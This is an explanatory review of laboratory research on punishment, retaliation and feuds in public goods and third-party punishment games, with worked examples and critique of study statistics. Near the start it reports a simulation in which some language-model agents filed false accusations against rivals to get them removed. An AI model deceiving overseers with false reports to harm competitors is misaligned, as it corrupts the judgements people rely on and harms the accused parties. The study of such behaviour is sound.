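# Retaliation and escalation when AI agents punish norm violations

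## Punishment games and what changes when the punished can strike back

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that group members expect of one another and back up with informal sanctions such as blame, exclusion or a fine. An enforcer is whoever imposes such a sanction on another party for breaking a norm. The enforcer gives something up to impose the sanction, and may lose more if the punished party replies with a sanction of its own. Economists call that reply counter-punishment, and "retaliation" means the same thing. Most of the experimental evidence on it comes from laboratory games that students play for real money. The other games build on two of these, the public goods game with punishment and the third-party punishment game.

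The question now arises for AI agents too, because developers are deploying them in shared settings where one agent's gain is another's loss and agents may be able to sanction one another. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated such settings with agents built on language models, let each agent report a rival for removal, and found that some agents filed reports falsely accusing rivals of breaking a norm. Whether such agents also strike back when punished is a separate question. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the public goods game with language models, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next.

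### The public goods game with punishment

The public goods game is a simple model of any common effort that tempts people to let others do the work, such as paying taxes or keeping a neighbourhood watch. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the same version of the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities from Boston to Muscat. Their rules are close to the standard ones.

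Four players who do not know each other's identity each receive 20 points. All four decide at the same time how many points to keep and how many to put into a group account. For every point in the account, each of the four players earns 0.4 points, whether or not that player contributed anything. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, write the payoff of player *i*, who contributes $c_i$, as

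$$u_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j$$

A player who contributes a point gets back only 0.4, so contributing always leaves that player worse off. The group gains, because each of the four players receives 0.4, for a total of 1.6. Each player ends with 32 points if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes.

In the punishment stage that follows, the players see what the others contributed, and each may assign up to 10 deduction points to any other player. Each deduction point costs the punisher 1 point and takes 3 points from the target. This 1-to-3 ratio, called the fee-to-fine ratio, is the usual one. Experimenters typically avoid the word "punish" in the instructions and speak of assigning points or reducing earnings, so as not to suggest what the stage is for. In the experiments of Herrmann and colleagues, the same four people played ten rounds together and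 never learned who had punished them.

If players care only about their own money, the punishment stage should make no difference. A deduction point costs its buyer money and brings nothing back in that round, so nobody buys one. Everybody foresees this when deciding what to contribute, so they see no threat and keep all 20 points. Kamei and Tabero note that adding a stage in which the punished can strike back changes nothing, because striking back costs money too. Any difference a retaliation stage makes among real people must therefore come from mistakes or from motives other than narrow self-interest.

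Real people do punish, and others respond by contributing more. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's *In the long-run we are all dead* (2012), groups contributed an average of 5.17 points out of 20 over 30 rounds without a punishment stage and 13.54 with one. Results like this made peer punishment look like a promising way to reduce free riding.

### One round with numbers

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each contribute 20 points and Dan contributes nothing. The group account holds 60 points, so each player receives 0.4 × 60 = 24. The three contributors kept nothing, so they have 24 each. Dan kept his 20 and has 44.

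Ann now pays 3 points to punish Dan, which takes 9 from him. In the standard game, the round would end there. If the game adds one more step, Dan can pay 3 points to punish Ann in return, which takes 9 from her.

| | Ann | Ben and Carla, each | Dan | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After contributions | 24 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| After Ann pays 3 to punish Dan | 21 | 24 | 35 | 104 |
| After Dan pays 3 to punish Ann | 12 | 24 | 32 | 92 |

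If Dan had contributed like the others, all four would have earned 32 points, for a group total of 128. His free riding gained him 12 points, but each of the others lost 8, so the group lost 12 overall. Ann's sanction destroyed another 12 points (her fee of 3 plus his fine of 9), as many as his free riding had, and Dan's reply destroyed 12 more.

Ann's sanction was also too small to make free riding unprofitable in this round. It left Dan with 35 points, when he would have earned 32 by contributing. She would have needed 4 points to cancel his gain and 5 to leave him worse off than if he had contributed. If the sanction still persuades Dan to contribute 20 points from the next round on, Ann earns 8 points more in every later round and recovers the 3 points she spent in the first of them. Once Dan has struck back, however, she is down 12 points, and to recover them she needs two rounds of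 contributions from Dan, who has just shown that he resents being punished.

Ben and Carla did best out of the quarrel. They spent no points on punishment, nobody punished them, and if Dan reforms they gain as much as Ann does. Ann ends the round with 12 points, less than the 20 she would have had if nobody had contributed.

### Punishment by an unharmed observer

In the public goods game, every contributor who punishes a free rider is also one of his victims. Ann may pay to punish him because she is upholding a rule or simply because she is angry about her 8 points, and her decision doesn't show which. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, tried to separate these motives by giving the power to punish to someone the offence had not harmed.

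Their simplest version adds an observer to the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. The dictator receives 100 points and may pass 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them to a recipient who has nothing. The observer has 50 points and may spend them on deduction points, each of which costs her 1 point and takes 3 from the dictator. Before she learns the actual transfer, she states how much she would spend in response to each possible transfer. The three play once, anonymously.

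An observer who cared only about her own earnings would never spend anything. At each transfer below 50, roughly 60 per cent of the 22 observers did. They spent more the less the dictator gave, and a dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average. (That still left him 58, more than the 50 of an equal split, so meanness paid a little.)

Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a prisoner's dilemma with an observer who could punish the players. Two players hold 10 points each, and each decides whether to keep them or give them to the other, with the experimenter tripling any points given. Of 24 observers, 11 punished a player who kept his points while his partner gave hers away. Only about a fifth punished when both players kept their points, and they punished more lightly. Observers thus treated the same act differently depending on what the other player had done, as one would expect if they were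 applying a norm of the form "cooperate if the other does".

This punishment can be read as impartial norm enforcement because the design removes other motives. The observer has lost nothing, so she has nothing to avenge. She will not meet the offender again, so she gains nothing from improving his behaviour, and she is anonymous, so she cannot earn a reputation for toughness. On this reading, she punishes because she thinks the dictator or defector did something wrong. Third-party punishment also mattered to Fehr and Fischbacher because many norm violations, such as failing to vote, harm nobody in particular, and groups could enforce few norms if only victims punished.

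Envy is the obvious alternative explanation. A dictator who gives away less than half has more than the observer's 50 points, and she may punish him only because he has more than she does. The prisoner's dilemma offers some evidence against this. Some observers punished players who had both kept their points, even though each player had 25 points when the observer decided and she had 40, so she had no reason to envy them.

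Outside observers also punished much less than victims did. In an experiment that compared the two roles, victims and other partners spent an average of 8.40 points to punish a defector, while observers spent 3.09 on a defector whose partner had cooperated. Each point spent took three from the defector, so the losses were about 25 and 9 points. Defecting gained 10 points, so punishment by one observer was not enough to make it unprofitable.

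Later work casts some doubt on whether third-party punishers are impartial. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring*, rebuilt the prisoner's dilemma experiment and, in some sessions, charged punishers a fee to make their sanction depend on what the target had done. Outsiders were no readier than victims to pay for this information, although impartial judges should be. When information cost money, people in the victim's position more often refrained from punishing, while people in the outsider's position more often punished cooperators and defectors alike. The evidence that unharmed people will pay to punish is therefore good, but the evidence that they take care to punish the right people is much weaker.

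### When the game goes on after the first sanction

In the standard form of both games, the punished player cannot retaliate. Dan cannot strike back at Ann within the round, and the dictator can never strike back at the observer. The enforcer therefore knows in advance that the fee is her only immediate cost, and the games measure her willingness to punish only at that price. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), the published version of the first experiment to allow retaliation, reports that cooperators punish free riders less when free riders can strike back.

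Anonymity also prevents revenge in later rounds. Some experimenters go further and give players new identification numbers every round so that nobody can track an opponent. Neither measure removes the wish for revenge. Herrmann and colleagues found that players who had received more punishment in one round spent more in the next on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Those players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects.

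Researchers have added retaliation to the game in two ways. The first adds a single stage for replies. In the working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) calls the usual design "one-sided" punishment and his own "two-sided". After the punishment stage, players learn who assigned them points, and only those who received any may assign points back. Without that restriction, a shrewd enforcer would wait until the last stage to punish, when no one could reply.

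His prices differ from those in the worked round. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's income from the contribution stage, and further points grew more expensive. With the incomes above, Ann's first point would cost her 1 and take 4.4 from Dan, while Dan's first point back would cost him 1 and take only 2.4 from Ann. The proportional rule therefore favours the poorer contributor over the richer free rider. Kamei and Tabero used the flat rate of 1 to 3 for both the sanction and the reply, so both sides could take away the same amount for the same cost.

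The second way is to let the players decide when the round ends. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) built such a game in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis used it again over 30 rounds with the 1-to-3 rate and the payoffs given above. After each punishment stage, everybody sees who punished whom. Another stage follows as long as somebody punished in the last one and players still have points to spend and to lose. Players keep the same identification numbers throughout, so they can also retaliate in the next round. A player whose earnings have fallen to exactly zero can no longer punish, but others can still punish him. This rule stops players from escaping retaliation by spending everything on an attack.

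With more than one punishment stage, players can do what the one-stage game does not allow: strike back, wait to see what others do first, punish those who left the punishing to somebody else, or punish those who struck back at an enforcer.

### The terms, with the same four players

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Second-party punishment | Punishment by the victim of the violation | Ann, who lost 8 points to Dan's free riding, pays to reduce his earnings. |
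| Third-party punishment | Punishment by someone whom the violation did not harm | An observer from outside the group pays to reduce Dan's earnings. |
| Counter-punishment, or retaliation | A sanction that a punished party imposes on its punisher in return | Dan pays to reduce Ann's earnings because she punished him. |
| Antisocial punishment | Punishment of those who complied with the norm or contributed more than average | Dan pays to reduce the earnings of Ben, who contributed 20 and did nothing to him. |
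| Higher-order punishment | Punishment for how someone punished or failed to punish | Ben punishes Dan for striking back at Ann. |
| Feud | A chain of at least two successive retaliations between the same parties or their allies | Dan strikes back at Ann, and Ann strikes back at Dan. |

These categories overlap. Dan's reply to Ann is counter-punishment, and because Ann contributed more than average, it is also antisocial punishment. In a one-stage game with anonymous punishers, an experimenter who sees a free rider punish a high contributor often cannot tell whether the free rider is retaliating or merely dislikes the contributor's generosity.

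Researchers also define antisocial punishment differently. Herrmann and colleagues count a sanction as antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Kamei and Tabero compare the target's contribution with the group average. If four players contribute 20, 20, 10 and 5, and the one who gave 5 punishes the one who gave 10, the punishment is antisocial under the first definition but not the second, because 10 is below the average of 13.75. Rates of antisocial punishment from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

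*Normative conflict and feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012) uses "feud" more loosely, for any sequence of mutual retaliatory sanctions. Requiring at least two retaliations excludes a single angry reply, like Dan's in the worked round. A game with only one stage for replies therefore cannot produce a feud within a round, because nobody can answer the reply. Such a round also cannot show escalation beyond that first reply, whether through heavier sanctions, a longer exchange or friends joining in. That requires the open-ended game or a way for players to recognise each other in the next round.

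## Why punished people retaliate

Dan spent 3 points to take 9 from Ann and gained nothing from it that round. Several motives could explain this. He may have been angry, or he may have thought Ann punished him to avenge her 8 lost points and cared little about the norm. He may have accepted that he had earned a fine but found 9 points excessive. If he regards contributing as optional, he may have denied doing anything wrong. He may also have hoped that losing 9 points would deter Ann from punishing him again, so that he could go on keeping his 20.

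Each motive implies a testable prediction. If Dan retaliates with future encounters in mind, he should not retaliate against somebody he will never meet again. If he suspects Ann of acting on a grudge, he should retaliate less against a punisher who has no grudge against him. If he objects to the size of the fine, he should retaliate more strongly against larger fines, whoever imposes them. If he denies the offence, he should retaliate most against people who punish him when he has done nothing. Anger is the hardest motive to isolate because any of the other grievances could cause it.

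### What fairness models predict

Economists' usual models of fairness explain Ann's sanction well and Dan's reply badly. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, for example, assumes that people care about their own money but also dislike earning less than others and dislike earning more. For player *i*, who earns $x_i$ and compares himself with player *j*, it reads

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

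where $\alpha_i$ measures how much he minds being behind and $\beta_i$ how much he minds being ahead. Ann has 24 points to Dan's 44. Paying 3 points to fine him narrows the gap from 20 to 14, which is worth the money to her if her $\alpha$ is above 0.5. Dan then has 35 points to her 21. If he strikes back, they end at 32 and 12, so he has paid 3 points to widen the gap from 14 to 20. Someone who dislikes inequality would not do that, and neither would someone who cares only about money.

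Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis (2020), in *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, conclude that such models leave no room for counter-punishment. That is slightly too strong, because an inequality-averse target might well pay to reduce the earnings of a punisher who took so much that the target ended up the poorer of the two. But an inequality-averse punisher has no reason to take that much, and the models cannot explain why people like Dan strike back while they are still richer than the punisher.

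Models of reciprocity, in which people repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm, look more promising, but Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis reject them too. They argue that people in these models punish to restore fairness, and that a free rider who has just been fined has no unfairness to correct. Mihok (2015), in *Intentions Matter*, partly disagrees. He thinks the principle of hurting those who hurt you does explain retaliation, but not why people would respond differently to the same sanction depending on who imposed it.

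### The same sanction from a victim and from an outsider

Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis designed an experiment to test the hypothesis that punished people consider why the punisher acted, and retaliate more readily when they can suspect an ulterior motive such as revenge (*Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, 2023).

Players A and B each start with 30 units, and A may take 0, 5 or 10 of B's. B can then pay a flat fee of 5 units to cut A's income by any multiple of 10 per cent, up to all of it. In the last stage, A can cut B's income on the same terms. Each player receives 5 extra units to cover the fee, so A can afford to retaliate even after a heavy sanction. They play once and never learn each other's identity.

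In one condition, with 40 students, the victim of the taking did the punishing. In the other, with 56, each B decided how much to punish an A from a different pair, who had taken nothing from him but could retaliate against him. Half of the students played A, so 20 people decided how to treat a victim who had punished them and 28 how to treat an outsider. Each A chose a response to each of the eleven possible cuts, from nothing to everything, before learning which one B had chosen. Economists call this the strategy method, and it let the experimenters compare responses to identical punishments even if victims and outsiders punished differently.

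Players struck back at victims in 54.5 per cent of cases and at outsiders in 32.8 per cent. Averaged over all the replies, including the decisions not to retaliate, victims stood to lose 41.4 per cent of their earnings and outsiders 25.2 per cent. (A case here is one stated reply, and the eleven replies include one to a B who had cut nothing, so these figures are not pure rates of retaliation.)

People retaliate more against harsher sanctions, but the increase is much smaller when the punisher is an outsider rather than the victim. In the fitted regression, each additional 10 percentage points of punishment raised retaliation by 7.7 points against a victim and 2.9 points against an outsider. The gap between the two conditions was small for light cuts and became pronounced once the punisher took more than half of A's income.

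Whether the punisher was a victim or an outsider mattered mainly for whether people retaliated at all. Among replies that did retaliate, the regression showed no significant difference in the amount of retaliation between the two conditions. In the supplement to the published paper, Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis classify players by their full set of answers. In this classification, 25 per cent of players facing a victim would never have retaliated, compared with 60 per cent of those facing an outsider.

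Envy cannot explain the gap. A victim who has just lost 10 units is usually poorer than an outsider, so an envious player would have more reason to attack the outsider.

To check that people do read more into a victim's punishment, the experimenters also surveyed 111 volunteers who had not played the game. The respondents imagined that they and another person each had 30 dollars, and that they took 10 from this person, who then reduced their earnings by 20 without keeping the money. This sanction leaves both with 20 dollars, so it is hard to call excessive, yet 77 per cent called it biased or somewhat biased. When the respondents then imagined the same sanction coming from a third person who had watched, 52 per cent judged the victim's sanction more biased, 19 per cent judged the observer's more biased, and 29 per cent saw no difference.

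### How far the evidence for suspicion goes

Using the survey to explain the experiment requires an inference, because the respondents were not the players and the study did not measure what the players who retaliated thought of their punishers. The survey question also did not define "biased". A second survey, which paid people for guessing the most common answer to the first, defined it as the likelihood that the punisher had acted on ulterior motives such as personal revenge. Respondents to the first survey may have meant something vaguer, perhaps only that the victim was angry.

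Most of the players in role A had taken nothing. Mihok reports an experiment with the same design, number of participants and retaliation rates, in which 40 per cent of the As (8 people) took something in the victim condition and 46.4 per cent (13 people) did so in the outsider condition. The other 27 were saying how they would respond to being punished for no offence, and the headline figures combine their answers with those of the takers.

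Retaliation was clearly stronger against victims among people who had taken 5 or 10 units. It was also somewhat stronger among those who had taken nothing, which the hypothesis does not predict, because a B who has lost nothing has no reason for revenge. This second difference was not statistically significant and, with so few people, could be due to chance.

The sample is also small for the main result. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis aimed for 100 people per comparison but write that laboratory closures during the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them. They calculated that a sample of 96 could reliably detect a difference in retaliation of 18.5 percentage points with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and of 37 points with the usual two-tailed test. The difference they found was 21.7 points. Mihok dates his sessions to February 2015, and his regression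 coefficients also match theirs, so the participants appear to be the same people. If so, the pandemic prevented the researchers from enlarging an existing sample.

The statistical tests do not quite agree either. One person's eleven answers are not independent evidence, so the cautious approach is to compare one average per person. When Mihok did this, he got a p-value of 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13 times in 100. For cuts above 50 per cent, the p-value was 0.058. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis describe a similar test on the average amounts but report a p-value below 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with his. Comparing the shares of people who would never retaliate, 25 against 60 per cent, counts each person once and gives a p-value of 0.014. This is probably the best single figure to rely on, and it supports the hypothesis but does not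 prove it.

*Making sense of punishment* (De Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer, 2023) provides better evidence that perceived motives matter. It reports four studies with 1,189 participants, including people whom the police or a court had recently sanctioned. The researchers distinguished five motives that people might see behind their punishment: to repair the offender's relationship with the group, to hurt the offender, to serve the punisher's own interests, to help the victim, or to protect society. People who were punished respectfully were more likely to see an attempt at repair and less likely to see malice or self-interest. In two of the studies, the researchers manipulated the perceived motive. Overall, people who saw an attempt at repair responded more cooperatively than those who saw malice or self-interest. These studies concern acceptance of the sanction and willingness to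 change, so they are only indirect evidence about retaliation.

Targets who suspect a punisher's motives can be right. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis avoid calling the suspicion a bias, because their data cannot show that anyone misjudged the punisher. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2025), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, point out that people can also punish to level earnings or to improve their own relative position, so a free rider who thinks his punisher merely wants to get ahead of him may be right.

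### What teams wrote before they struck back

Asking people in advance how they would respond to sanctions, known as the strategy method, has another drawback: they aren't yet angry because they haven't been punished. Mihok raises this worry but cites a survey of 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play, only four of which found a clear difference. Kamei and Tabero observed people who had just lost money and recorded their discussions about what to do next.

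In the experiment, 336 students at the University of York played 15-round public goods games in groups of four players. Each player was a single student in some sessions and a team of three in others. Teams chatted online for a minute before every decision, then each member submitted a number, and the median counted as the team's choice. Half of the sessions had a punishment stage and a single stage for responding to punishment. The chats are the most useful part of the design because team members had to give each other reasons during the experiment.

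Two coders independently read the teams' chats and marked which reasons appeared in each. The reasons for striking back included emotion, the wish to prevent future punishment, the cost, and fear of further retaliation. Only emotion predicted how much teams struck back. Teams spent about 0.8 points more on striking back when a member proposed it for an emotional reason. Kamei and Tabero conclude that emotion alone drives counter-punishment.

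The data are too limited to justify the word "alone". The finding rests on only 22 acts of retaliation, out of 69 opportunities. The code for emotion also required someone to suggest retaliating, and a team in which someone suggests it is more likely to retaliate, whatever the reason.

Kamei and Tabero also did not test emotion against strategy. They used only codes with a Cohen's kappa above 0.4, a measure of agreement between coders that discounts agreement by chance. Of the ten codes specific to the reply stage, only emotion and reluctance because of the cost met this threshold. The two codes for deterrence, wanting to prevent future punishment and believing that earlier retaliation had worked, both scored 0.00 and were excluded.

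The coders disagreed about these two codes in fewer than 2 per cent of the chats, so the low scores mean that they hardly ever marked such talk and did not mark it in the same places. This is some evidence that teams rarely planned to frighten off their punishers, since they would presumably have discussed it. But the design gave them little reason to plan this. The groups stayed together for all 15 rounds, but the labels identifying each team changed every round, so a team could not build a reputation for hitting back.

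Kamei and Tabero also compared how strongly people retaliated against different kinds of punisher. Individuals took an average of 1.93 points from those who had punished a below-average contributor and 2.93 from those who had punished antisocially. Teams took 1.73 and 1.33 points respectively. None of these differences was significant at the 5 per cent level, and they ran in opposite directions for individuals and teams. If people retaliated mainly because they thought they had done nothing wrong, antisocial punishers should have lost clearly more points, since their targets had contributed at least the average.

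Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis likewise found no significant link between how much a player had taken and how readily they retaliated. Mihok found that the players who took the most were the most likely to retaliate, which he interprets as a sign that retaliators are more antisocial. Neither result suggests that sincere belief in one's own innocence explains much of the retaliation in these games. The norms in these games were simple, however, so the results may not hold when people disagree about what a norm requires, which Nikiforakis and colleagues studied as a cause of long feuds.

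### Retaliation with nothing to gain

People retaliate even when they have nothing to gain from it later. In a game played once and anonymously, striking back cannot deter anyone from punishing them in future, yet three-quarters of the players who faced a victim in the taking game were willing to pay to retaliate at some level of punishment. Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis had already found in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) that many people retaliated against an unaffected third party who had punished them in a single encounter; Mihok puts the share at 35 per cent.

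That does not make deterrence irrelevant. Krasnow et al. (2016) argue that outsiders intervene against wrongdoers because of a psychology that evolved to deter mistreatment of themselves, and that such a psychology can misfire in situations unlike those that shaped it. An anonymous laboratory game is one of those situations. Their argument concerns third-party punishers, but it would apply equally well to the people they punish: anger at a sanction may exist because it once made punishers think twice, and a student who will never meet her punisher again still feels it. On this view, emotional and strategic retaliation differ in what the person has in mind, while the anger serves the same purpose as the calculation. (An AI agent has no such evolutionary history, so whether it has comparable motives needs evidence of its own.)

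The one-shot experiments also don't measure strategic retaliation, only how much people retaliate when they have nothing to gain. People who expect to meet again may retaliate more, because they have a strategic reason to do so as well as the same anger.

Retaliation against outsiders is the hardest to explain, since the outsider has no loss to avenge and the target has no future benefit to expect. It also matters most to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by appointing neutral enforcers. In the taking game, 40 per cent of the players were prepared to retaliate against an outsider at some level of punishment. The game's design may explain some of this retaliation. The outsider played the same role as the victim and had been exposed to taking by his own partner, so a suspicious A could see him as siding with others in his role. He was also another student, without any authority to punish.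 Third parties who enforce norms in daily life often hold power over the offender, and Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis suggest that this power helps protect them.

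## How the threat of retaliation deters enforcers

An enforcer who thinks her target may strike back has to count that risk as part of the price. Call the fee $f$, the chance of retaliation $q$ and the loss it would bring $L$. If she values the sanction at $v$ points, she has reason to punish when

$$v > f + qL$$

Suppose Dan would take 9 points from Ann if he retaliated against her 3-point sanction. (All numbers here are illustrative.) If Dan cannot retaliate, Ann will punish whenever the sanction is worth more than 3 points to her. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he will retaliate, it must be worth more than 3 + 9/3 = 6 points. If the chance is one half, it must be worth more than 3 + 9/2 = 7.5 points.

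Part of $v$ may be Ann's satisfaction at seeing Dan punished, and the rest is money. Ann gains 8 points in every round in which Dan contributes his 20. If only one round remains, a sanction that reforms him with probability $p$ is worth $8p$ points to her. Without retaliation, she breaks even if the sanction has a 38 per cent chance of reforming him. The break-even chance rises to 75 per cent if the risk of retaliation is one in three, and to 94 per cent if it is one in two. These figures are lower if more rounds remain, because she could gain the 8 points in each of them.

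If Dan reformed, the three contributors would gain a total of 24 points a round, which easily justifies a cost of 7.5, but a self-interested Ann counts only her own 8. Nikiforakis expects larger groups to punish less because everyone benefits from enforcement but only the enforcer faces retaliation.

This simplified condition treats $q$ and $L$ as fixed, but people retaliate more against heavier sanctions, so Ann could reduce her risk by fining Dan less. It also assumes that she cares only about the average loss, whereas someone who dreads a quarrel would need a higher $v$ before imposing a fine.

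### Fixed and changing groups

For the first experiment with retaliation, Nikiforakis recruited 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Sixty of them played ten rounds of the public goods game without punishment and ten rounds with a punishment stage and a single stage for replies, some in one order and some in the other. Of the sixty, 24 stayed in the same group of four throughout each game and 36 changed groups every round. The other 24 were controls, who played with ordinary punishment, to which nobody could reply. The working paper gives these average contributions, out of 20 points:

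| | No punishment | Punishment with replies | Controls, no punishment | Controls, punishment without replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.54 | 8.37 | 6.35 | 14.78 |
| Changing groups | 3.59 | 5.03 | 6.90 | 10.40 |

(For changing groups with replies, Nikiforakis gives an average of 3.77, but the three equally large sessions he lists average 5.03.)

These averages do not by themselves show that retaliation ruined enforcement. In fixed groups, punishment with replies multiplied contributions by 2.4, while ordinary punishment multiplied them by 2.3 among the controls. The controls contributed more from the start, and there were only three control groups under each arrangement, so they are a weak basis for comparison.

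The effect of retaliation is clearer in how contributions changed over time. In fixed groups that could retaliate, contributions began at about 12 points and fell to around 3 by the last round, when 54 per cent of players gave nothing. Changing groups that could retaliate also ended at about 3 points. In their last round, fixed control groups still contributed 12.5 points and changing control groups 9.25.

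In Nikiforakis's experiment, players who faced possible retaliation used about one in eight of their opportunities to punish. He found that they imposed significantly fewer sanctions than players in the Fehr and Gächter (2000) experiment on which he had modelled his own, although they had more free riding to punish. *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) gives a clearer figure from the published version of Nikiforakis's experiment. Among players who changed groups every round, 89.6 per cent punished somebody when targets could not retaliate, and 68.8 per cent did so when targets could.

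Targets retaliated against only 25 per cent of the sanctions in changing groups and 30 per cent in fixed ones, but even these rates raise the expected cost of punishing. At the experiment's prices, a contributor with 24 points who assigned 2 points paid a fee of 2 and stood to lose 4.8 if her target replied in kind. With a one-in-four risk of retaliation, the expected loss is 1.2 points, so her total expected cost rises from 2 points to 3.2. The observed rates cover only the sanctions that people imposed. If they spared the targets they feared most, the risk of retaliation from those targets was probably higher than these rates suggest.

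In fixed groups, people who did punish imposed larger sanctions on average than punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment (2.20 points against 1.71), but in changing groups they imposed smaller ones (1.47 against 1.90).

Besides raising the cost of punishing, retaliation seems to have lowered $v$ by making sanctions less effective. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 89 per cent of the players punished in fixed groups and 78 per cent in changing groups contributed more afterwards. In Nikiforakis's experiment, the figures were 30 and 29 per cent. Even players who did not retaliate were reluctant to contribute more. Nikiforakis suggests that they had noticed how little others punished and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

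Two of the fixed groups illustrate the difficulty. In one, a player assigned 77 punishment points over the ten rounds without getting the others to contribute more, and eventually cut his own contribution. In another, three players gave all 20 points for most of the game and hardly punished the fourth, who never gave more than 13. From the seventh round on, the three sharply reduced their contributions.

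Groups with punishment and replies to it earned less than groups without punishment in nine of the ten rounds when membership changed, and in six of the ten when it did not. By the last two rounds, earnings were nearly equal, largely because players had almost stopped punishing and contributed little more than they did without punishment. Nikiforakis's published article also reports that groups with punishment and replies earned less than groups without punishment.

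Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that groups playing 30 rounds with open-ended retaliation did not systematically earn more than groups without punishment, even though the longer game might have given enforcers time to recover their costs. Retaliation doesn't have to ruin cooperation, however, because letting players talk to one another can offset the damage.

### Revenge alone and wider sanctions

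In Nikiforakis's design, bystanders could not take part in counter-punishment. In most real groups they can use higher-order punishment, for example against people who leave enforcement to others, and this might restore the enforcement that retaliation deters.

*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated the two effects by controlling what players could see. At the University of Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each of five treatments. Players' labels changed every round. Every treatment except the first added at least one more stage in which any player could punish any other.

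| Treatment | Punishment stages | What players learn after the first punishment stage | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | Nothing about who punished whom | 15.49 |
| No Revenge | 2 | Who punished the others, but not who punished them | 16.17 |
| Full Information | 2 | Who punished whom | 10.59 |
| Revenge Only | 2 | Who punished them, but not who punished the others | 7.21 |
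| Six Stage Full Information | 5 | Who punished whom, after every stage | 9.93 |

Retaliation alone lowered contributions by 8.3 points (Baseline versus Revenge Only). When players could also see how others had punished, it lowered them by 5.6 points (No Revenge versus Full Information). Both effects were statistically significant. Wider sanctions raised contributions by 3.4 points where revenge was possible and by 0.7 points where it was not, but neither difference was significant.

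With six groups per treatment, the experiment could detect only large effects, and groups varied widely. One group in Revenge Only averaged 16.01 points and another 2.15. Wider sanctions did not make up for retaliation here, but this evidence is too weak to show that they are useless.

Players in Revenge Only earned an average of 19.94 points a round, almost exactly the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Players did worse with five punishment stages. Their average earnings stayed below 20 in every round and were negative in the early ones, partly because some players retaliated against each other several times in the same round.

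Denant-Boemont and colleagues also followed individual enforcers from one round to the next. In Revenge Only, for every point that players who had punished more than average received in the second stage, most likely as retaliation, they imposed about half a point less in the next round. Denant-Boemont and colleagues write that light punishers held back too, but the coefficient they report for this group is positive, so the evidence for deterrence is good only for heavy punishers.

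When players could see how the others had punished, they sanctioned those who had punished less than average, and those players punished more in the next round. Under the enforcer's condition, a player who expects to lose $s$ points for doing nothing should punish when $v + s > f + qL$. Pressure from bystanders can offset fear of the target's retaliation, though in this experiment it did so only partly.

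In the treatment with five punishment stages, sanctions rose sharply in the last stage, when nobody could retaliate. Denant-Boemont and colleagues think players were punishing some earlier conduct that they had waited to sanction for fear of retaliation.

Fear of retaliation alone does not explain these results, however. Players in Revenge Only could also have waited to punish low contributors until the second stage, when nobody could retaliate, but in that stage they punished low contributors no more than others. They may have been preoccupied with avenging earlier punishment, or they may have given up on the free riders.

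In No Revenge, players who had been punished still tended to attack those who had punished others heavily, apparently guessing that the same people had punished them. Even so, contributions stayed slightly above the baseline. An enforcer may therefore benefit from anonymity even when her target can reasonably guess who she is.

### When the enforcer has no stake in the offence

Observers punish less than victims do, so even a small risk of retaliation might stop them. But they also face less retaliation, and the condition does not determine which effect is larger.

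In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis had people play a three-person game only once and let the target strike back at the observer. The threat of retaliation made observers much less willing to punish selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour was still exactly as common as when observers could punish safely, although it should have increased if fear of punishment deters it. The researchers call this result puzzling.

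Perhaps the observers' punishment was never strong enough to deter anyone, so weakening it changed nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher's results fit this explanation, since players still earned more by being selfish, even after one observer's fine. A direct test would compare both versions of the game with one that has no observer. If the explanation is correct, selfish behaviour should be about equally common in all three.

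Another possibility is that offenders did not foresee how much the threat would deter observers, and they could not learn this from a game played only once. Nikiforakis's repeated game offers some support, because his players' contributions started close to those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment and fell behind only as the rounds went on. If so, people who played the three-person game repeatedly would become more selfish as they noticed observers letting offences pass.

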